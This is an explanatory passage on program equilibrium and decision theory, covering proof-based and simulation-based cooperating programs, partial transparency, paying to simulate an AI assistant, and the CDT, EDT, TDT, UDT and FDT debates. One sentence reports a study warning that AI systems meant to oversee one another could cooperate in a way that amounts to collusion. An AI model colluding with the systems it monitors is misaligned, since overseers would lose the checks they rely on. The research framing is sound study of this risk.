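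Some other assumptions gave slightly less cooperation. Adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot reduced the share of fully cooperative populations to 97.5%. The second program gives DefectBot an advantage over DupocBot by cooperating with it. Under the assumption that the proofs in the undecided matches fit within the length limit, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation and the rest were still defecting when the simulation ended.

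The simulations give DupocBot two advantages. Every population starts with some DupocBots, so DupocBot never has to spread from a single copy. The payoffs also include no penalty for proof search. In a fully cooperative population, CooperateBot gets the same payoff of 2 as DupocBot without any search, so even a small penalty would let CooperateBot gradually replace DupocBot until DefectBot could invade.

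### Seeing only part of the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues also model programs that cannot read each other's code in full. Each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. A "transparency map" determines which belief each submitted program produces. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the right program, the result is the usual program game. If the belief is the same for every program, players learn nothing and are in effect playing the base game.

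They adapt each of the eight programs to this setting by adding a caution level α between 0 and 1. The adapted DupocBot checks each candidate in its belief for a proof of cooperation and adds up the probabilities of those that pass. It cooperates if the total is at least α. Suppose it assigns probability 0.7 to an opponent that provably cooperates with it and 0.3 to DefectBot. It then cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8. Unlike the original, it can cooperate with a defector, as it does here if α is 0.6 and the opponent is in fact DefectBot.

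Revealing some information about the players' programs does not always change the equilibrium outcomes. A player has undetectable deviations if they can always replace their program with one that gives the opponent's program the same belief but takes whichever action the player prefers. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which each submits a single program have the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the base game, in which neither player randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both programs cooperate. Player 1 can switch to a program that produces the same belief but defects. Player 2's program still cooperates, so player 1 gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome when each player submits a single program.

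If the opponent sees only how a program responds to a fixed set of test inputs, a player can deviate by submitting a program that passes every test and defects on all other inputs.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

To measure the effect of partial information, Duclaux and colleagues varied how concentrated the beliefs were on the actual opponent. The probability of each candidate falls as its distance from that opponent grows. One measure of distance is the number of programs in the library against which two programs act differently. The other is the number of edits that turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code. The transparency level t is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so a level of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits on average.

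At each caution level, full cooperation became possible in equilibrium at a particular level of transparency and remained possible at every higher level:

| Caution α | Lowest t for full cooperation, distance in behaviour | Lowest t for full cooperation, distance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

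Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these thresholds. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they kept cycling and both players cooperated in about a fifth of matches. Duclaux and colleagues see these results as a reason to control what AI systems can learn about one another when they are meant to oversee each other, because their cooperation could amount to collusion.

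The clean thresholds depend on the assumption about the undecided matches. If the proofs in those matches do fit within the length limit, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria then also appear in some ranges of low transparency and disappear before the high-transparency range begins, so more transparency does not always mean more cooperation.

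The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their information. Each program in the library is at distance 0 only from itself, so at every level above 0 the actual opponent is the most probable candidate in the belief. A program that chose the most probable candidate would identify its opponent correctly every time, even at a level of 0.01. The adapted programs don't do this because they only add up probabilities and compare the total with α.

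## Programs that simulate each other

Searching for proofs helps only if the program can prove something useful about its opponent's code, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will output. A program can run its opponent without understanding it, but if two programs simply run each other, the simulations nest forever and neither program finishes.

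*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses randomness to end the infinite regress of programs simulating each other. Its epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the resulting action.

When two copies play, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each run has probability ε of ending this chain, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. The last run cooperates, and every earlier run makes the same move as the run it simulates, so both programs always cooperate.

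Now suppose the opponent is some other program, which cooperates with probability p. The epsilon-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the standard payoffs, the opponent gets 3 times that probability, minus p:

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + p(2 − 3ε)

As long as ε is below 2/3, this increases with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 2. Two epsilon-grounded FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium. An opponent cannot cheat by cooperating only in simulations, because its input is the epsilon-grounded FairBot's code both in a simulation and in the real match.

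Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. DefectBot gets 3ε against it, and the program itself gets −ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain. At ε = 0.1, two copies need 10 runs on average and DefectBot gets 0.3. At ε = 0.01, they need 100 runs and DefectBot gets 0.03.

Talking to Filan in 2026, Oesterheld agreed that most of these runs are wasted effort. Two proof-searching FairBots have no such trade-off, since the length of their proof doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld suggested using a compiler (software that translates a program into machine instructions) that recognises the pattern. It could draw the length of the chain at random instead of making the nested calls, or detect that every link only copies "cooperate" and output "cooperate" immediately. The compiler would still have to prove facts about the opponent's code, but only a few specific ones that it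 is built to look for.

### Playing a repeated game in simulation

The epsilon-grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat. The run that ends the chain of simulations cooperates without any information about the opponent, as tit for tat does in the first round. Every other run copies the move of the opponent it simulates, as tit for tat copies the opponent's previous move. Only the outermost run's move is actually played.

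Oesterheld's general version works for other two-player games and other strategies. The programmer chooses an opening action, which the program plays with probability ε, and a rule for responding to the opponent's simulated action. The program inherits properties of the corresponding repeated-game strategy, such as how much an opponent can exploit it.

The rule can depend only on the opponent's last move. This excludes the strategy of defecting forever after a single defection, which requires a longer history. It also excludes "win-stay, lose-switch", in which a player repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise. A program would need to run more than one simulation to use either strategy, which would turn the chain of simulations into a tree.

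### Why three players are too many

A program with two opponents has the same problem if it simulates both. Each run starts two new runs with probability 1 − ε, so it starts 2 − 2ε on average. If ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, and the expected number of runs grows with each level of simulation. At ε = 0.1, it is 1.8 at the first level and about 357 at the tenth.

Some of these trees still die out by chance. Let h be the probability that a run halts. It halts if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations halt:

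h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the halting probability is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1 it is 1/9, so a program run on its own would fail to halt with probability 8/9.

Simulating one opponent at random avoids the problem and is enough for some games. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, anyone who copies a defector punishes everybody, so it doesn't matter who defected first. But Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can punish another player only by transferring 3 units of payoff from that player to the third. If player 1 simulates player 2 and finds that it defects, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is defecting unprovoked or punishing player 3.

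Their solution is to decide how deep the simulations will go before running any of them. Each program receives its randomness as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and looks for the first number below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so the program acts as though two rounds have already taken place. To find out what happened in them, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened lists:

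- for round 1, the list that starts at 0.04
- for round 2, the list that starts at 0.35

A program that receives the list starting at 0.04 acts at once because its first number is below ε. A program that receives the list starting at 0.35 simulates only round 1. Every simulation belongs to an earlier round than the program that runs it, so the process must end. The original program then has a complete history of two rounds and can apply any repeated-game strategy to it.

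The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but most of the runs are duplicates. If the programs store their results, three players need only three different runs for each earlier round, or about 300 in total on average at ε = 0.01.

### Shared randomness

If all the programs receive the same random list and use the same ε, they all simulate the same history. The match is then equivalent to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Cooper and colleagues use this equivalence to prove a folk theorem. Any payoffs that the players could obtain by coordinating their random choices, for example with a shared coin toss, can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than their minimax value.

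*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) had already used shared randomness to make such programs halt with more than two players. There, a shared device tracks how deeply nested each program is and signals all the programs at a given depth to stop together. Cooper and colleagues let the programs do this themselves by passing on the list.

Programs may also have private random numbers, which complicate punishment. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a thief who randomly chooses which of 20 resources to steal, where the others can stop the theft only if they know which resource the thief will choose. If the choice depends on private numbers, simulating the thief on the shared list doesn't reveal the target. The programs in the folk theorem therefore treat any use of private randomness as an offence. Filan doubted that independent programmers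 would settle on such a rule, since a player might reasonably think its private random numbers were its own business. Oesterheld thought this was a fair point and suggested tolerating private randomness in games where it does little harm.

The scheme also requires the players to agree on the list and on ε. According to Oesterheld, if players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt but no longer correspond to a repeated game. If they use different lists, they have no shared randomness.

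### Three pirates without a shared list

Without a shared list, each program must run its simulations on a private list. Two programs may then simulate quite different histories, and one may punish a player while the other continues to cooperate.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. Pirate 1 can instead defect and take 14. The other two can stop her only if both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. With a shared list, pirates 2 and 3 detect a defection in the same simulated round and both hire lawyers, so pirate 1 does better to cooperate.

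Now suppose the lists are private and pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. She bases the decision on the number that follows the first one below ε in whatever list she receives. That number is the same in every round that a given opponent simulates, so simulating more rounds provides no further chance of catching her. Each of the others detects the defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what she really does. The probability that both hire lawyers is 9/16, and she then gets 9. Otherwise she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, for an average of 13. Her expected payoff is

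(9/16) · 9 + (7/16) · 13 = 10.75

which is more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If the others punish her by defecting instead, she gets about 10.66.

More elaborate simulations cannot solve this. Cooper and colleagues consider all "simulationist" programs, which use the other programs only by running them, except those that would punish a player by refusing to halt. Each program's random list determines how deep its simulations go, and a program can detect a deviation only if its simulations go deeper than the deviator's.

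Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose she defects whenever she reaches it. To deter her, pirate 2 must detect the defection with probability at least 3/4, so he must reach depth t + 1 with at least that probability. But pirate 2 could then defect whenever he reaches t + 1, and to deter him, pirate 1 would have to reach t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of t, so full cooperation is impossible.

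For games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Cooper and colleagues recover the folk theorem with private lists alone, except for payoffs exactly at the minimax value and bargains that need coordinated randomness.

Some other games become manageable if only one program simulates. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who then receives $6 and can either keep it all (greedy) or return $4 (fair). Player 1's program simulates player 2's program and sends the money only if the result is "fair". If player 2's program is greedy with probability q, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). At q = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 from always being fair. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both results are "fair", the payoff becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never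 more than $2. Only player 1's program needs to simulate, because player 2's program can be "always be fair". Exactly which outcomes simulationist programs can sustain without shared randomness remains an open question.

### Simulation meets proof

Two people who write programs separately may choose different methods, one simulating and the other searching for proofs. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld proved that the epsilon-grounded FairBot and the proof-searching FairBot cooperate with each other. The argument again relies on Löb's theorem:

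1. If PA proves that the epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the epsilon-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So if PA proves that the epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates. Both programs therefore cooperate.

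CIMCIC, which searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, needs only the second line. PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and the epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with the epsilon-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε = 0.01, for example, it cooperates when θ = 0.95 and defects when θ = 1.

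With a suitable θ, and ε at most 2/3, any two of these four programs form an equilibrium and cooperate. The programmers don't have to agree in advance on a method or on the text of a program.

Oesterheld's proofs mostly leave out limits on time and proof length, but these limits could still prevent cooperation in practice. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second, copies the result, and defects if it runs out of time. It would cooperate with an epsilon-grounded FairBot if the simulation finished, but it may run out of time first.

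### Cooperating with a program that always cooperates

Like FairBot, the epsilon-grounded FairBot fails to exploit CooperateBot. Filan objected that most things in the world are not agents, and a program that treats a water bottle as a partner will miss many opportunities. Oesterheld replied that whether to exploit CooperateBot depends on where it came from. He would try to exploit such programs in a tournament with many careless entries, but if someone who knows the theory submitted CooperateBot, they may have had a reason.

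For instance, a player might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot. The second cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, the third cooperates if the opponent cooperates with the second, and so on. An opponent that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 if it meets CooperateBot, but loses at least 2 if it meets the second program, which then defects. Defecting against CooperateBot therefore doesn't raise the opponent's expected payoff unless the player is much more likely to choose CooperateBot than the second program.

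Programs that are safe to exploit are also hard to identify. A program could run its opponent against DefectBot to test whether the opponent still cooperates, but, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out, an opponent that can read the code it is playing against can detect the test and behave differently. Exploiting an opponent is safe only if it would still cooperate if the program itself defected. Simulating the opponent against the program's actual code doesn't determine this, and Oesterheld regards the known alternatives, such as checking whether the opponent ever reads its input, as tricks.

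### Robustness without a definition

Oesterheld's 2018 paper *Robust program equilibrium* doesn't formally define "robust". He told Filan that when he and his co-authors presented their later work at a conference, a game theorist found this strange. Two CliqueBots do as well as two epsilon-grounded FairBots by the standard of program equilibrium.

Intuitively, harmless changes to a program should not destroy cooperation. Some changes, such as moving a space, are clearly harmless. Others are harder to judge. For example, Oesterheld sees no obvious answer to how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, and he expects the answer to depend on the game.

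One partial criterion is that a program should respond to what its opponent does and not to how the opponent's code is written. Cooper and colleagues try to make this precise by defining simulationist programs. A program could still respond to the wording of code indirectly, by running its opponent against programs that compare texts. To prevent this, they allow a simulationist program to run the others only on the submitted programs or on programs that are themselves simulationist.

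Even so, responding only to behaviour doesn't guarantee that independently written programs will cooperate. The programs in the folk theorem with shared randomness respond only to behaviour, yet their authors still have to agree on a list, a value of ε and an outcome. The compatibility of the four programs is better evidence of robustness, though it covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious outcome to aim for.

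### Paying to simulate

Often only one side can simulate the other, and doing so costs money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies ordinary games in which one player can pay to learn the other's action before choosing their own.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from the company Bobble. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice can't simulate the assistant, she expects it to defect and walks away, so neither gains anything.

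Now suppose Bobble shares some of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do. If she pays, she trusts the assistant only if the programmer finds that it will cooperate. If she always paid, Bobble would have no reason to let the assistant defect, so she would be wasting her money. If she never paid, the assistant would defect. In equilibrium, Alice therefore randomises whether she pays, and Bobble randomises whether the assistant cooperates.

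Let t be the probability that Alice trusts the assistant without checking, and suppose she checks otherwise. In thousands of dollars, Bobble gets 25 if the assistant cooperates and 150t on average if it defects. These are equal at t = 1/6, so Alice checks with probability 5/6. Let d be the probability that the assistant defects. Alice gets

25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts it without checking, and

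25(1 − d) − 7 if she checks.

These are equal at d = 0.07. On average Alice then gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, so both do better than if she walks away.

A lower price doesn't make Alice check more often. At $1,000, she still checks with probability 5/6, because that keeps Bobble indifferent, but the assistant defects only 1% of the time. The old outcome also remains an equilibrium at any price above zero, because Alice has no reason to pay for a check if she is sure that the assistant will defect.

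Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. In these games, both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if that player could openly commit to an action first. Except in some games with ties, allowing simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

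In other games, simulation can hurt the player who has it, even if it is free and optional. Suppose the row player can simulate the column player in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the row player simulates, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will respond with Up. The row player then gets 1 and the column player gets 2. This is an equilibrium, because the row player cannot gain by giving up the free simulation once the column player has chosen Right.

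Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two players could start a business that would earn them 100 each. Player 2 would protect the profits with a four-letter password. Player 1 could steal the money by guessing the password but would go to prison for a wrong guess, so without simulation player 1 doesn't try and the business goes ahead. If player 1 can easily simulate player 2's choice of password, the theft becomes safe. Player 2 foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

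In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never help the player being simulated. In some other games, both players benefit only if the amount deducted from the simulator's payoff for simulating is neither very small nor very large. Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation helps is computationally hard for games in general.

The model assumes that a simulation reveals the exact action, including the result of any random choice. It also assumes that the simulated agent cannot tell a simulation from the real interaction, and that the code is genuine. This last assumption fails if Bobble shows Alice one program and runs another, or changes the program after she has checked it.

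## Choosing the output of one's own algorithm

FairBot, DupocBot and the epsilon-grounded FairBot follow fixed rules for responding to an opponent, and never compare what they would get from each action. An agent that does compare its options defects against its own copy if it uses CDT. If it uses EDT, it cooperates, but it also avoids harmless acts that are merely a sign of bad luck. From 2009 on, writers on the forum LessWrong looked for a rule that would cooperate with a copy without avoiding such acts. They proposed that an agent should choose the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs.

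### Setting the output instead of the act

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) summed up his timeless decision theory (TDT) as the rule that an agent should choose as if it determined the output of its own computation. His 2010 paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives a fuller account.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Anyone who imagines a different sum should imagine it on both displays. The paper uses the term "subjunctive dependence" for the way two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function. A copy of an agent depends on the agent's decision function in this way, and so does a predictor who works out what the function will return.

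The rules differ in what they change when the agent imagines choosing an act a. Let Eₓ be the expected value given everything the agent has observed, x. Let do(…) be an operation on the agent's model of the world that sets one variable and recalculates only what depends on it. The agent picks the a that maximises

EDT: Eₓ[U | my act is a]

CDT: Eₓ[U | do(my act = a)]

TDT: Eₓ[U | do(my computation returns a)]

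Under EDT, everything correlated with the act varies with it. Under CDT, only the effects of the act vary, and a copy's choice or an earlier prediction stays fixed. Under TDT, the copy's choice and the prediction vary too, but anything merely correlated with the act stays fixed.

A TDT agent therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It expects the same payoffs as an EDT agent in both cases, so these cases do not distinguish the two rules.

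The theories give different answers to the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and TDT agents smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on what they decide. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper supports treating this problem differently from Newcomb's problem with the case of a CDT agent that can make binding commitments in advance. The agent commits to taking one box, since this will cause the predictor to fill it, but has no reason to commit to not smoking.

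The smoking lesion is a poor example, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with anything. They recommend using other problems instead.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a lift to the city if it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She can't enforce payment, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent would pay. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

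Once in the city, a CDT agent compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. An EDT agent refuses too, because it already knows that it has survived. The driver foresees this and will probably leave both of them behind. Their average results, measured against a free lift, are

an agent that would pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

an agent that would refuse: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

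The agent that would pay does better as long as the driver is right slightly more than half the time.

A TDT agent pays. It knows it is in the city, but it got there because of the driver's prediction, which depends on the computation the agent is now running. If the agent sets the output of that computation to "refuse" and recalculates everything that depends on it, then in the resulting model the driver left the agent behind. This works only if the calculation allows the agent's location to change. A version of TDT that held the location fixed would refuse.

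Defenders of CDT can say that the agent does badly because it cannot bind itself beforehand, and that its decision rule is not at fault. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory this way for a different set of cases. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) traces the implications of this defence for several other debates and suggests rejecting it. Yudkowsky and Soares add the practical objection that binding yourself takes foresight and often money, while an agent that simply acts as it would have committed to act needs neither. Some causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent may want to replace its own decision rule before it meets such problems.

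### Counterfactual mugging

A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You know all this, and the coin has landed tails.

Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

and being someone who refuses is worth 0. After tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. The predictor need not be very good for the conflict to arise. If it is right with probability r, paying adds ½ × 10,000 × (2r − 1) to the expected winnings and takes away $50, so the policy of paying is better whenever r exceeds 0.505.

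CDT and EDT agents refuse once they have seen tails. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, adds that an EDT agent agrees if asked at any point before it learns how the coin landed. A CDT agent agrees only if asked before the predictor examines it, because after that its decision can no longer affect the prediction.

A TDT agent also refuses. Its computation influences the prediction but not the coin. Once the agent has updated on tails, it assigns heads probability 0, so the $10,000 adds nothing to its expected utility.

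### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, was trying to piece together Yudkowsky's unpublished theory, and came up with a different one that LessWrong later called updateless decision theory (UDT). He pictures the world as a program that calls the agent's code as a subroutine. The agent may be unsure which program the world is, so it considers several. On receiving an input X, it asks how those programs would run if its code returned Y on that input, and picks the Y that maximises

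Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

Here E₁ is a complete history of the first program, E₂ of the second, and so on, and P_Y gives the probability of each combination of histories if the code returns Y. The agent uses the input X to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, but never to rule out programs or histories. Every event that depends on the code's output for X can vary with Y, while the original weight on each possibility stays fixed.

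Dai analyzes counterfactual mugging as a short program, with the sides of the coin reversed. The agent still gives each result of the toss a weight of ½ after seeing one of them, so it pays.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The best predictions depend on the earlier draws because they match the proportion of red balls left in the urn. The agent gets the same answers as ordinary Bayesian updating by choosing the outputs that would score best across all possible orders of the balls.

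The first version of UDT had a flaw, which Dai corrected in 2010. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows an agent the result and lets it choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing unless the two choices match. The original rule chooses an output for each coin result separately. If the agent gives probability s to choosing $20 in the other case, then $20 has an expected value of 20s and $10 has an expected value of 10(1 − s). The agent takes the $10 whenever s is below 1/3, so an agent that expects itself to choose $10 will do so in both cases, even though choosing $20 in both would pay more.

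The corrected rule, known as UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy f, which assigns an act to every possible observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best policy without looking at its input, and then does whatever that policy prescribes. In the example, "always $20" is worth 20, "always $10" is worth 10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing.

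### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) combines TDT's method of setting an output with UDT's refusal to update. Yudkowsky and Soares define it as choosing the a that maximises

E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution before the observation, and G is a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on mathematical facts. FDT(P, G, x) is the variable for the output of the agent's decision function on these inputs. The observation x determines which variable the agent sets, just as Dai's input does. Everything that doesn't depend on that variable stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, but use this simpler one because the difference doesn't affect their examples.

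| | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city** | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| **Counterfactual mugging, after tails** | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

UDT and FDT are in the same column, but UDT conditions on the agent's output or policy, in the style of EDT, while FDT alters a graph, in the style of CDT. According to the wiki entry, Soares has written that Dai does not endorse the use of graphs.

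EDT and FDT recommend different actions in a problem that replaces the smoking lesion. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends you a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't.

When the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, because paying means that there are no termites and a loss of $1,000, while refusing means that there are termites and a loss of $1,000,000. Under FDT, let t be the probability of termites. If the agent's decision function returns "pay", the letter comes only when there are no termites, and the expected loss is 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t). If it returns "refuse", the expected loss is only 1,000,000t, since paying has no effect on whether there are termites, so the agent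 refuses.

### Acts that the agent knows will hurt it

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and that nobody will ever blackmail you again. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers tend not to target agents that refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

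Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same consequence in an example with larger stakes. A blackmailer starts a program that will publish a damaging secret unless she receives $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000 and hurt her too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of the agents that would refuse. An agent that would pay always loses $1,000, while an agent that would refuse loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. The FDT agent therefore refuses even after it receives the demand, and loses $1,000,000. It would pay only if her error rate were above 0.1%.

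MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, objects that this violates a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one. The FDT agent gives up a sure $999,000 for the sake of situations it knows it is not in.

A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that a perfect predictor would never have blackmailed an FDT agent, so the supposed loss is impossible. Schwarz answers that he means a very reliable predictor, not a perfect one, so the loss does sometimes happen. Another reply is that you can't assume you are the real agent, since the predictor's forecast contains a version of you that faces the same demand. Schwarz says he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

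The two sides still disagree about whether it matters how the agent came to face the choice. Schwarz concedes that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, because people treat them differently. But he prefers to compare how agents do once they face a given problem, however it arose, and by that measure CDT agents usually do better. He admits that he can't prove his measure is the right one, and that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares call their own conclusions odd, but they think a theory is odder if its followers predictably get less of what they want.

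### When two processes compute the same function

An FDT agent must know what else in the world depends on its decision function. This is easy when there are two copies of one program. MacAskill argues that in other cases there is often no clear fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm, which would leave FDT without a definite recommendation.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the match needn't be exact. A calculator that occasionally fails is still good evidence about what another calculator will show, and a predictor's imperfect model of an agent is similarly good evidence about what the agent will do. But their formula takes the graph G as given, and they describe finding such a graph from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

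Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could build a purely statistical predictor for Newcomb's problem today, using facts such as a participant's age, course grades and birthplace. It would be far from perfect, but CDT and EDT disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Since this predictor never models anyone's reasoning, it seems to resemble the lesion more than the calculator, so an FDT agent should take both boxes. Suppose we add a questionnaire about how participants make decisions, then a rough model of their reasoning, and finally a full simulation. The FDT agent has to start taking one box at some point in this sequence, even if the predictor's accuracy has barely changed, but FDT doesn't yet specify where.

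Schwarz makes a related point with an example about procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father followed FDT and faced exactly the same choice. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place stays childless and happy. A commenter objected that such a chain of fathers can't go back forever. Schwarz answered that the father's choice only needs to be probably the same, and that in this version he sees no meaningful sense in which FDT agents do better.

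### In defence of the older rules

Neal thinks concrete examples favour CDT. He argues that taking both boxes is plainly right with the statistical predictor, since nothing you think in the room can change what is in the opaque box. But he believes a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, and if a simulated mind can be conscious, you can't tell whether you are the participant or the simulation. Suppose you give each possibility probability ½ and care about what the real participant receives. Taking one box then gains ½ × 1,000,000, because if you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box. It costs only ½ × 1,000, so CDT recommends taking one box. The wiki entry notes that agents who reason this way may also pay in counterfactual mugging, whether they follow CDT or EDT.

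This answers much of the case against CDT for predictors that simulate, but it does not solve the problem of copies. Neal holds that it is correct to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to stay at home in a large election, on the usual assumptions about what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a smaller vote, in which ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote and each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If all ten follow CDT and know this about the group, each votes only if it is already convinced that the others will. Ten FDT agents see that they are reasoning in the same way, so they all vote.

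Schwarz suggests changing what the agents want instead of how they decide. If each of two copies cares about the other's payoff as much as its own, the standard payoffs become 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 if only one defects and 0 for mutual defection. Cooperating is then better whatever the other copy does, so CDT recommends it. A vengeful CDT agent would also refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises in a world like ours. His proposal helps a designer who can choose an agent's values, but not a selfish agent that is already facing its copy.

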